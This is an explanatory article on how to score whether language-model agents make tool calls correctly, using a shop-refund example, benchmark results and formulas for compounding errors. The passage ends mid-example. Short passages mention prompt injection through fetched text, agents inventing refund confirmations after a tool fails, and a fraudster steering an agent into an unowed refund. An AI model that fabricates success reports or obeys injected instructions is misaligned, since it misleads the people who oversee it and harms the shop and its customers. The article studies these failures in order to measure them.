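# Measuring whether a language model calls tools correctly before giving it autonomous access

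## Tool calls and what it means to make them correctly

A language model produces text, so on its own it cannot look up an order in a shop's database or send money to a customer. Developers let it do such things by connecting it to tools, which are functions in other software that search, calculate, read records or change them. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies its inputs, known as arguments. Other software then carries out the request. A model that works this way, usually over many calls, is called an agent.

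Tool-use fidelity is how reliably a model makes tool calls correctly. Developers measure it to decide whether an agent may make several calls in a row without a person approving each one. They can't judge it from the model's prose, because a model that writes well may still refund the wrong payment.

### The loop

A program called the harness sits between the model and the tools. Two AI companies' developer guides, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, describe what it does in nearly the same steps.

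1. The harness sends the model the user's message together with a list of schemas. A schema is a machine-readable description of one tool: its name, its purpose, its arguments and their types.
2. The model replies with ordinary text, or with one or more tool calls.
3. The harness reads each call and runs the matching function.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
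5. The model continues, either with another call or with a final answer.

Many systems put a check between the second and third steps. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a version of the loop in which the model only proposes an action, and the software validates it before anything runs.

The model never executes a tool or sees the code behind it. As Anthropic points out, it receives only the schema and the result. A vague description can therefore cause a competent model to make a bad call. OpenAI suggests that developers ask whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the information the model gets. A fidelity score therefore applies to a model together with its schemas and harness, and may not hold if any of them changes.

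Take a shop's support agent. A customer writes that the shop charged €40 twice for order A1047. Among the agent's tools is `issue_refund`, with this schema in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a payment, in full or in part.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payment_id": {"type": "string"},
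      "amount_eur": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["payment_id", "amount_eur"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A correct run contains three calls, one after another:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "get_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A1047"}}

{"id": "call_2", "name": "list_payments",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A1047"}}

{"id": "call_3", "name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"payment_id": "P882", "amount_eur": 40}}
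```

The `id` lets the harness match each result to its call. The first call returns an order that belongs to this customer, with a total of €40. The second returns two €40 payments, P881 and P882, made a minute apart. The third refunds P882, and the model then writes to the customer. The third call depends on the second because the customer's message doesn't include the number P882, and the model can get it only from the result of `list_payments`. The full record of such a run, with its messages, calls, results and changes, is called a trajectory.

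### The five parts of fidelity

Fidelity covers whether the model calls a tool, which tool it calls, what arguments it passes, in what order it makes calls, and what it does with the results. A refund, for example, can go wrong at any of these points.

The agent may tell the customer that €40 is on its way without having called any tool. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) calls one form of this *phantom usage*, in which the model's reasoning mentions using a tool but no call follows. Needless calls also count against fidelity. If the customer only wants to know what the word "refund" means, the agent has no reason to fetch any payments. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, found that Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78% of questions that needed none, while Qwen2.5-72B, another older open model of about the same size, never did. Sometimes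 the agent should ask a question before making a call, as when a customer complains of a double charge but leaves out the order number the agent needs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, tested 57 models on tasks patterned on real user logs and found that the models frequently made a call in such cases instead of asking.

After deciding to call a tool, the agent may still pick the wrong one. It might choose `cancel_order`, which stops the delivery and leaves the double charge in place. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) distinguishes confusing related tools (its example is sending a text message when the user asked for an email) from choosing a tool unrelated to the request. It also has a category for plausible names of tools that don't exist, such as `refund_payment` in this case.

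The arguments must also be correct. An agent might call `issue_refund` with 80, the sum of the two payments, or with 4000, because it took the field to be in cents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, cites evidence that models tend to invent a plausible value for a missing argument when they should ask for it.

The order of calls matters when one call needs the output of another. `get_order` and `list_payments` both need only the order number, so either can go first. But an agent that calls `issue_refund` before `list_payments` has no payment number, and must leave the field empty or make one up. *ToolCritic* (2025) describes the same effect, in which a premature call leads to missing arguments. Its error detector reports only the primary mistake, to avoid counting one mistake several times.

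Finally, the agent may make every call correctly but mishandle what comes back. For example, `list_payments` may show that the bank has already reversed the second charge, but the agent refunds it anyway. Or `issue_refund` may return the status "pending review", but the agent tells the customer that the money has arrived. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for accounting agents, counts misreading a result, an error message or a status as a tool-use failure in its own right.

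*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early paper in the field, covered four of these five parts by training a model to choose which tool to call, when, with what arguments and how to use the answer. Order hardly came up, because the model made at most one call per input and could not feed one tool's output into another. *ReAct* (2022) had already introduced a way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write calls to about 1,600 machine-learning functions, and counted calls to tools that don't exist separately from incorrect calls to real ones. According to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), researchers then moved to training on large sets of example calls and, from 2024, to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model based on the results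 of its tool use.

### Errors of form and errors of meaning

A syntactic error is a call that the software cannot parse or that breaks the schema, such as one with a missing bracket, the word "forty" where the schema requires a number, or no `payment_id`. The harness rejects the call, so no money moves, and the model usually gets an error message and can try again. A semantic error is a valid call that executes and does the wrong thing. For example, the harness will run a refund of €80 even if the amount is wrong, because 80 is a valid number. Albayaydh and colleagues call these "structurally plausible but semantically incorrect actions".

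Developers can prevent most syntactic errors. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema, and recommends leaving it on. No similar setting exists for semantic errors, which make up most of the rest. Yu and colleagues sorted the mistakes of sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arguments of the wrong type made up 1% to 3.5% of each model's errors, wrong values 7% to 15%, and wrong tools 8% to 31%. Stronger models have since appeared, and these shares do not measure how often any model fails, but they suggest that a test that checks only whether calls are valid would miss most errors.

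The boundary between the two kinds depends partly on how the developer writes the schema. If a field accepts only values from a fixed list, some wrong values that would otherwise be accepted are rejected. OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in anything their software already knows. In its example, a refund function takes no arguments and the application supplies the order number, so the model cannot get that number wrong.

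A model can also choose the right action but have its call rejected. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with redesigned tool interfaces, including one that merged the tools. The researchers scored the same runs twice, first rejecting every call that broke the new schema, then executing each such call as the original action it stood for. On the merged interface, the success rate of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was 69 percentage points higher under the second method. The typical error was calling a tool by its original name. For a few other combinations of model and interface, the success rate was higher when the calls were rejected, by up to 13 points, because the model got another try. Anyone who reads a low score needs to know which kind of error produced it, since renaming a tool is much easier than teaching a model to read a payment list.

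### Reading and writing

`get_order` and `list_payments` are read actions, which return information without changing the shop's records. `issue_refund` is a write action, which makes a change. Xu describes actions ranging from low-risk, read-only queries to irreversible operations such as payments, and argues for more checking, or a person's confirmation, for the dangerous ones.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard through which software offers tools to models, lets developers label these differences by marking a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent, meaning safe to repeat with the same arguments. For refunds, the idempotent label matters most. Suppose `issue_refund` times out after the money has left the shop's account. An agent that tries again may pay out another €40 unless the payment software recognises the repeat, whereas a second `get_order` does no damage. By default,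 a tool without labels counts as one that writes, may destroy something and is unsafe to repeat. The labels are only hints, so they don't stop a tool marked read-only from deleting files.

Read actions can also do harm. If the agent enters another customer's order number, `get_order` may put a stranger's address into the conversation. Text that a tool fetches from outside can also contain an attacker's instructions. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, models cannot reliably tell such instructions apart from the user's own.

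### Task success and good intent

An agent can get the customer the €40 by luck, so checking the outcome alone is not enough. An agent that skips `get_order` never checks that the order belongs to the person writing. If the order does belong to them, the refund goes out, the database ends up in the correct state, and a test that checks only the outcome records a success. The same agent would also refund a stranger who had got hold of an order number.

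An agent can also succeed without the tool by answering from memory. To rule this out, Soni had the tools return values that contradict what a model has probably memorised, so only a model that uses the result can answer correctly. A similar problem appeared in earlier work by Schick and colleagues, who kept a call in their training data if its result made the following text sufficiently easier to predict. By that measure, a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" counted as helpful, although it returned information about a pop single that was irrelevant to the text.

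Likewise, an agent can fail a task even when its fidelity is good. If the payment service is down, an agent can make the right calls and truthfully report that it could not issue the refund. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that many benchmarks give this agent the same score as one that invents a confirmation, because neither reaches the correct answer. This is a serious defect for a shop using the score to choose between the two agents.

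A well-formed call can still serve a bad purpose. If a fraudster talks the agent into a refund the shop does not owe, the agent makes three well-formed calls with exactly the arguments the fraud requires. If anything, high fidelity makes a badly directed agent more effective. Albayaydh and colleagues put valid but harmful calls in a separate category. They cite ToolEmu, a 2023 test with simulated tools for uses such as banking and health records, in which even the safest agent failed with potentially severe consequences in 23.9% of cases, often after filling a gap in its instructions with an unwarranted assumption. The models in that test are old, but the reviewers also have other evidence for their broader conclusion that capability and safety are only partly correlated.

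### Several calls in a row

A person who approves every call can stop the €80 refund before it is sent. Once an agent is allowed to make several calls on its own, nobody checks the ones in between. Anthropic's coding agent asks for approval of each action by default, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that newer users let it run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. In other companies' software built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

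Experienced users interrupt the coding agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they have not stopped supervising it. Interrupting works well for code because a programmer can usually restore it, but it helps less when a refund has already gone out. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, but nearly half of the sampled actions came from software engineering, and the share could be very different for an agent that issues refunds.

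Later calls also build on earlier results. Suppose the model writes A1074 instead of A1047 and fails to detect that the order belongs to someone else. `list_payments` then lists the wrong payments, and `issue_refund` sends €40 to the wrong customer. The second and third calls are correct given the earlier results. Albayaydh and colleagues report that most agents have limited ability to detect and undo an early mistake, so it carries through the rest of the run. Even small error rates accumulate over a chain of calls, and a permission gate (the rule that grants or withholds autonomous access according to test results) has to allow for that. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 60% of the tasks that needed a single call and 44% of those that needed several.

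## Scoring a single call

The simplest tests of tool use give a model one request and a list of tool schemas, then score the call it writes. An ordinary program usually does the scoring, which makes it inexpensive and repeatable. The program can check the call against the schema, compare it with answers that a person has marked as acceptable, or execute it and compare the result with the expected one, but each of these methods misses some errors.

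The shop agent should refund €40 on payment P882, and we compare four versions of its call. The first is correct. The second gives the amount as "forty", and the third gives it as €80. In the fourth, the customer's message quotes payment P881, and instead of calling `list_payments`, the model guesses that the duplicate charge has the next number. The guess is right, so the text of this call is identical to the first.

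### Three scoring rules

Schema validation checks that the tool exists and that all required arguments are present and have the right type. It rejects the call with "forty" and accepts the other three. It doesn't need a reference answer, so a developer can also run it on live traffic. But a model running in a strict mode like OpenAI's should pass this check even if the refund is wrong.

To catch the €80 refund, the scorer needs the answer. A parser first turns the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which breaks a piece of code into its parts: here the function name, the argument names and the values. The scorer then looks up each value in a list of acceptable ones:

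```json
{"issue_refund": {"payment_id": ["P882"], "amount_eur": [40]}}
```

Spacing and the order of the arguments make no difference. The value 80 is not on the list, so that call fails. The refund call with the guessed payment number passes, because nothing in its text shows where the number came from. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* for one of the most cited benchmarks of tool use. They chose it partly because none of the functions has to run, so it scales to thousands of them.

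Executing the call lets a test give credit for correct calls that its author didn't foresee. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, part of a collection of ready-made tests, reproduces a case in which a die shows a six 60% of the time and the user wants the chance of exactly five sixes in twenty rolls. The expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, which returns about 0.0013. A model could instead calculate the chance of exactly fifteen rolls that are not sixes, with `k=15` and `p=0.4`, and get the same number. Comparing results accepts both calls, while a syntax-tree match rejects the unexpected one.

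Scoring a call by executing it only works if the result reveals the fault. If `issue_refund` returns only `{"status": "accepted"}`, a refund of €80 looks the same as one of €40. Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *PluginEval*, a Chinese-language benchmark. When their process for building test cases skipped the step that checks the content of calls and results, the false positive rate rose from 0% to 78%.

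| Refund call | Schema validation | Syntax-tree match | Execution, if the tool returns only a status |
|---|---|---|---|
| P882, 40 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| P882, "forty" | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| P882, 80 | misses the fault | rejects | misses the fault |
| P882, 40, number guessed | misses the fault | misses the fault | misses the fault |

A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show which fault occurred. *RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks, in order, whether the tool's name is on the list the model received, whether the argument names fit the schema, and whether the user's request supports each value. Scoring stops at the first failure, so the developer knows what to fix. The last check needs no reference answer, but it suits only requests that contain everything the call needs. In the shop example, it would fail P882 because that value comes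 from `list_payments` rather than the user's request.

Models can get better at passing checks of this kind without their calls becoming much more accurate. The researchers told six small models when a call had failed and allowed up to 15 attempts. The share of calls that passed every stage rose from 44% to 59%, but agreement with the reference answers rose only from 0.51 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models had mostly learned to write calls that looked well supported.

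### Why exact matching is too strict

Many arguments have more than one right value. If a customer wants a delivery moved to 4 March, one model may write `2026-03-04` and another `4 March 2026`. "NYC" and "New York" are the same city. If `issue_refund` had an optional `currency` field that defaulted to euros, a call that set it to euros would do the same thing as a call that left it out. A scorer that compares raw text accepts only one version of each.

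The scorer can remove some of these differences by putting calls into a standard form before comparing them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a checker that sorts argument names, writes numbers in a single format and ignores the order of calls where it doesn't matter. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) also standardises argument values before comparing them. Lists of acceptable values handle much of the rest. The test's author can include both names for the city and both date formats, and allow `currency` to be absent. BFCL keeps its reference answers in a separate folder named `possible_answer`, according to *BFCL Evaluation Type*, NVIDIA's guide to running the benchmark.

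Lists work for fields with a few right answers, but nobody can list every acceptable wording of an email to a customer. Even a short list involves judgement. The customer in the example paid twice for one order, so refunding P881 instead of P882 would return the same €40. Whether P881 belongs on the list depends on how the shop keeps its books, and an author who lists only P882 has decided that question, perhaps without noticing.

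Xu and colleagues use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two sets of arguments mean the same thing. The judge accepts aliases and different formats, but it must reject a range of dates where the reference has a single day. That strictness seems right, because wrong dates and times were the most common argument error for all five models they tested, occurring in 8% to 10% of the requests that needed a call. Three human reviewers confirmed between 88% and 93% of the argument errors the judge reported, so the judge makes mistakes too. If a developer controls the schema, requiring one date format in it is often easier than making the scorer handle every format.

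### Accuracy, precision and recall

For a set of cases that each need one call, tool-selection accuracy is the share in which the model chose the right tool:

$$\text{tool-selection accuracy} = \frac{\text{cases where the model called the reference tool}}{\text{all cases}}$$

This ignores the arguments, so the €80 refund counts as correct.

When a request needs several calls, a model can make too many or too few, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. Precision is the share of the model's calls that were correct, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the model made. F1 combines them. If the model made $M$ calls, the reference has $N$, and $C$ of them match, then:

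$$P = \frac{C}{M}, \qquad R = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the agent calls `get_order` and `list_payments`, then issues two refunds, one for each payment. Three of its four calls match the three in the reference, so precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. F1 is fairly high even though the extra refund meant the customer got the goods for free.

The same formulas apply to arguments. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated conversations about flights, hotels and similar services, pairs each reference call with the model's most similar call to the same tool and then counts the matching arguments. If the agent's only mistake is to refund €80, its tool F1 is 1, but its argument F1 is 0.75 because it got both order numbers and the payment number right and the amount wrong. An average over arguments gives the refund amount the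 same weight as any other argument.

### Strict scoring and partial credit

Partial credit shows a developer how close an agent came to being right, but a shop deciding whether to let the agent send money needs to know how often everything was right. T1-Bench reports both kinds of score, and the second is much lower. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a tool F1 of 93% and an argument F1 of 90%. Under the benchmark's pass rule, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 51% of tasks, and in all three attempts on 34%. GPT-5.4 had F1 scores of 88% and 84%, with pass rates of 37% and 21%.

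The pass rule has three conditions, and a conversation that misses any of them scores zero:

$$\text{Pass} = 1 \quad \text{only if} \quad R_{\text{tool}} = 1,\; R_{\text{param}} = 1 \;\text{ and }\; EM_{\text{output}} = 1$$

The last term is the share of reference calls whose exact output appeared somewhere in the conversation. All three conditions check only for what the reference contains, so none of them measures precision. The agent that refunded both payments therefore passes, because it made every call it should have made and the extra one is not penalized. Tolerating extra calls is sensible for read actions, but a rule used for refunds should also include a condition on precision.

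Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolCall*, converted seven public benchmarks to one format so that they could score the same runs strictly and flexibly. Let $P_i$ be the calls the model made in case $i$ and $G_i$ the reference calls. The two scores for choosing tools are:

$$\text{Strict Precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(|P_i| = |G_i| \text{ and every tool name in } P_i \text{ is correct}\big)$$

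$$\text{Flexible Precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{correctly named calls in } P_i}{|P_i|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, and the scorer adds an empty entry to $P_i$ for each call the model left out, so that omissions lower the score. On conversations with several turns, Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.0% on the strict measure and 34.8% on the flexible one. Of the eight models listed for the main test, seven scored zero on the strict measure. Partial credit is useful because a measure that gives almost every model zero cannot show which is better.

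Despite its name, Strict Precision compares only the names of tools, so it would give the €80 refund full marks. Liang and colleagues score arguments separately, once by exact match after standardising the format and once with a tolerance for similar wording. On single-turn requests, 30.3% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's calls passed the exact match and 47.9% passed the tolerant one. Some of the difference is equivalent wording that exact matching wrongly rejects, but the rest may be real mistakes. The tolerant match accepts a call if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, is at least 0.7. If the scorer compares all the arguments as one text, "payment_id P882 amount_eur 80" shares three of its four words with the correct version, so it scores 0.75 and passes.

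### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

BFCL comes from the Berkeley group that trained Gorilla, and it has grown from single calls to long tasks. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the official software, lists what each version added. Version 1 scored single-turn calls by their syntax trees. Version 2 added "live" questions, contributed by companies and open-source users. Version 3 added conversations with several turns and tasks with several steps. Patil and colleagues announced version 4 in July 2025, with web search, memory and a test of sensitivity to format. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide from a toolkit for running benchmarks, lists 22 sets of questions in five groups:

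| Group | Weight in the total | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | Searching the web, with and without text previews of the results; storing and recalling facts in three kinds of memory |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Conversations with full information, with a missing tool, with a missing argument, and with a very long context |
| Live | 10% | Single-turn calls on questions contributed by users |
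| Non-live | 10% | Single-turn calls on questions written for the benchmark, in Python, Java and JavaScript |
| Irrelevance | 10% | Requests that none of the available tools can serve |

Both single-turn groups contain the same four kinds of question. "Simple" cases offer one tool and require one call. "Parallel" cases require several independent calls, and "parallel multiple" cases require several calls and offer a choice of tools. In "multiple" cases, the model chooses among several tools and makes one call, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains, although NVIDIA's guide describes these cases as several calls in sequence.

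The scoring rules for these groups, which *UniACE* (2026) restates as instructions for an LLM judge, require an exact match on the tool's name (including capitalization), the argument names, and the number of calls.

The number of available tools affects how often a model calls them correctly, at least for small models. Garimella and colleagues took questions from BFCL and added randomly chosen, unrelated tools. Their six models, all with fewer than four billion parameters, passed the staged check on 63% of calls with up to 50 tools, but on only 9% with 100 or more. Larger models may do better, but a score from a test with five tools is not a reliable guide to how an agent with 200 will perform.

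### Declining to call

In the irrelevance tests, the correct response is to make no call. For example, a customer might ask about the weather when the shop's agent only has tools for orders and payments. There is no reference answer, so the scorer only checks that no call appears. A model that never called anything would get a perfect score, so the result means little without the model's scores on tests that require calls. BFCL also has a small set of live questions on which the model should call something, but they do not count towards the total.

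Training can improve a model's accuracy on multi-turn tasks while lowering its accuracy on irrelevant requests. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a model whose multi-turn accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.6% after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Its accuracy on irrelevant requests fell from 88.8% to 75.0% on the non-live questions and from 81.1% to 74.4% on the live ones.

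Testing whether a model notices that something is missing is harder. Two of the four multi-turn sets, with 200 conversations each, are meant to do this. At one turn the benchmark withholds a tool or a value that the request needs, and the model should ask for it or explain the problem. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scorer skips that turn. The reference has no calls there to compare against, so a model that guesses loses no points unless the guess makes a later turn fail. The benchmark once checked this turn, but its maintainers removed the check after eight days. They said they would assess whether the model acts correctly once it has the information.

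The user in these tests follows a fixed script and never answers the model's questions, but the next scripted message supplies the missing item anyway. If the model then asks again to be sure, it fails because it makes no call on a turn where the reference has one. An agent that checks the order number twice before refunding €40 would do badly on these tests.

Liu and Han devised a fairer measure from BFCL's own questions. Each conversation with something missing has a twin in which the same request is complete. On 223 such pairs, they recorded whether the model attempted a call that changes something, and averaged two rates:

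$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{acts} \mid \text{complete}] + \Pr[\text{holds back} \mid \text{incomplete}]\big)$$

A model that always acts or never acts scores 50%. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, for an average of 80.7%, the highest of seven models. BFCL's own scoring of the same conversations placed it sixth, at 32.7%. The confidence intervals of the top six models overlap on the new measure, so their order is uncertain. In a second experiment, Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask questions. Its BFCL scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points on the sets they tested, with no detectable change in how well it decided when to act.

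*RealControlBench* (2026) closes the gap differently, by adding an LLM judge at the turn in question. A conversation passes only if the model makes no premature call at that turn and either asks for what is missing or explains the limitation. A check of this kind is worth adding for an agent that handles refunds, because a guess at that turn can send money to the wrong person.

### What one total hides

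Version 4 combines the five groups, each scored from 0 to 100, into one number:

$$\text{Total} = 0.4\,A + 0.3\,M + 0.1\,L + 0.1\,N + 0.1\,I$$

The letters stand for agentic, multi-turn, live, non-live and irrelevance. The agentic score is the average of the web search and memory scores, so each of those makes up 20% of the total.

The most recent scores here come from researchers who ran BFCL themselves, not from the official leaderboard. In the August 2026 runs by Xu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 74.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 73.7% and GPT-5.4 68.6%. Stronger models have appeared since. The ranking also depends on the test. On NexusRaven, another function-calling benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 82.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 66.7%.

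Two runs with scores for every group show how the total is calculated. EvalScope's sample run of Qwen-Plus used only ten questions per set, so it is an illustration, not a measurement of the model. *TOUMAII* (November 2026) gives full results for Granite 4.1 3B, a small open model from IBM.

| Group | Qwen-Plus (EvalScope) | Granite 4.1 3B (*TOUMAII*) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic (40%) | 35.8 | 17.3 |
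| Multi-turn (30%) | 37.5 | 23.0 |
| Live (10%) | 85.0 | 76.5 |
| Non-live (10%) | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| Irrelevance (10%) | 95.0 | 76.0 |
| Total | 52.1 | 37.8 |

A model that scored 52.1 in every group would have the same total as Qwen-Plus, but it would make far more mistakes on single calls and be much better at long tasks. Scores also vary within groups. Qwen-Plus got 50% of the ordinary multi-turn conversations right, 20% of those with a missing argument and 10% of those with a missing tool. Its agentic score of 36% combines an average of 17% on memory with 55% on web search.

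Gains in one group can also cancel losses in another. With the version 4 weights, the fine-tuned model that became worse at declining irrelevant requests gains 1.4 points for its multi-turn improvement, but loses 1.0 on the irrelevance tests and about 0.3 on the non-live questions. Its total would barely change, although it now makes many more calls it shouldn't.

Granite's total is also incomplete, because the researchers left out web search, which needs a paid connection to a search service. The table lists 1.00 for web search, and BFCL's software counts any group of tests that wasn't run as zero. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) instead drops web search and rescales the other weights to add up to 100%, which would raise Granite's total from 37.8 to 47.0 with the same answers. Neither total is comparable with that of a model that took every test. A shop whose agent never searches the web can ignore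 that part and look separately at the scores for single calls, multi-turn conversations and declining.

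## Scoring a chain of dependent calls

A model that gets nearly every call right can still often fail at tasks that need many calls. If each call is correct with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before it, and the agent never repairs a mistake, the probability that all $n$ calls in a chain are correct is $p^n$.

| Accuracy per call | 3 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
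| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest chain, $H_s$, that a model completes with probability $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If 90% of runs must be free of errors, an accuracy of 99% per call allows about 10 calls, and 99.9% allows about 105. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. Neither assumption holds for real agents, which sometimes do better than the formula predicts as a result.

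### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

A mistake can make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn. They then rewrote the conversation so that some of the model's earlier totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect.

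Reasoning models have a related weakness, though. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps in a task and comparing accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time, largely because that version also had longer lookup lists. A per-call score from short tests is therefore likely to overestimate accuracy on long chains.

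But agents often notice their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,403 errors by agents that used desktop applications and websites. Without help, the agents fixed 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. If an agent with 99% accuracy per call repaired half its errors, its effective accuracy would be 99.5%, and it would complete about 90% of 20-call chains instead of 82%. However, repair helps less with write actions that the agent can't undo, such as refunds.

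In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), an analysis of 23,392 runs by ten models, success on long tasks was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper emphasises shortfalls like this one, but on average the ten models did better than predicted. Their success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, compared with a prediction of about 34%.

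A slow decline doesn't prove that agents repair their mistakes, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose every call succeeds on half the tasks in a test, and each call succeeds 90% of the time on the other half. Average accuracy per call is 95%, which predicts 36% success over 20 calls. The actual rate is 56%, because the easy half always succeeds.

Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents might face a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task, but concluded in 2026 that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao showed that a curve of success against task length can't support that conclusion either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. A test therefore has to score the individual steps to measure how the risk changes within a chain.

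### Accuracy after a correct history and after the model's own

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, score each step under two conditions. In one, the model sees a history in which every earlier call was correct, and $p$ is the share of steps it then gets right. In the other, the model continues from its own earlier calls, right or wrong, and the share is $g$. A step counts as right only if both the tool and the arguments are correct. The loss is the fraction of the first score that disappears in the second:

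$$L = 1 - \frac{g}{p}$$

The history grows longer in both conditions, so if length alone causes errors, $p$ falls too. $L$ measures the loss caused by the model's own earlier mistakes.

Noorain and colleagues' "routing tasks" are chains of one to eight tool calls. Each tool takes a whole number, applies a formula whose constants the model never sees, and returns another number. The model passes that number to the next tool, which it must choose based on whether the number is even or odd. If the model calls the wrong tool, it gets a different number, which changes what it should do from then on.

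The results for llama-3.1-8b, a small open model, were:

| Calls in the chain | Tasks | $p$ | $g$ | $L$ (89% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 (0.082 to 0.222) |
| 4 | 65 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 (0.311 to 0.474) |
| 6 | 65 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 (0.607 to 0.766) |
| 8 | 23 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 (0.574 to 0.772) |

In chains of six calls, the model got 57.2% of steps right when it worked from a correct history and 17.9% when it worked from its own. On the first call, it made 21 errors in both conditions. On later calls, errors rose to 40 with its own history but stayed near 20 with a correct one, so the length of the history can't be the main cause of the increase.

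A second small model, allam-2-7b, had almost the same loss, 0.684, at six calls. But its choices tended to go against the even-or-odd rule, so it was hardly performing the task.

The study used small samples and tested no proprietary models. Daily limits on a free hosting service left the researchers with 273 tasks for llama-3.1-8b and only 49 for llama-3.3-70b. The three larger models also scored close to the maximum. Qwen3.6-27b made no errors in 298 steps, so the test could not measure how an error would affect its later calls. Llama-3.3-70b's errors seemed to do no further damage in chains of four, but six of its seven errors fell on the last call, when there were no later calls to affect. In chains of six its loss was 0.190, an estimate based on 12 tasks. A low loss may therefore mean only that a model makes its errors late in the chain.

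Much of the loss in the table again comes from compounding errors. If each call succeeds with probability 0.572 and every call after an error counts as wrong, about 21% of the calls in a six-call chain will be correct on average, not far from the 17.9% observed. Noorain and colleagues scored chains this way, and the effect of one error on all later calls became the paper's main finding.

### What a fixed reference trajectory cannot show

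Noorain and colleagues compared each call with a reference trajectory, the sequence of calls marked as correct. Of the 869 steps that models took after an earlier error, none matched the reference. The scoring rule almost guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence that the models never recover. Each step in the reference contains a specific number. Once a model has called the wrong tool, it doesn't receive the next number and can't calculate it, because the constants are hidden. It could match the number only by chance, with odds of about 1 in 100,000. A model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would therefore get the same score as one that never did.

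Statistical fitting doesn't solve the problem. The researchers also fitted a model with a parameter for how badly an earlier error damages later calls. The scoring rule fixes that parameter at 1, but the fitted estimates were 0.92 and 0.73, and the standard checks on the fit showed nothing wrong.

Their remedy is to score each call against the value the model actually holds. If the model has the wrong number but applies the rule to it correctly, the call counts as correct. Sinha and colleagues similarly scored each addition in a running total from the total the model had reached.

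Take again the shop agent that writes A1074 instead of A1047 and refunds another customer's payment, here P907:

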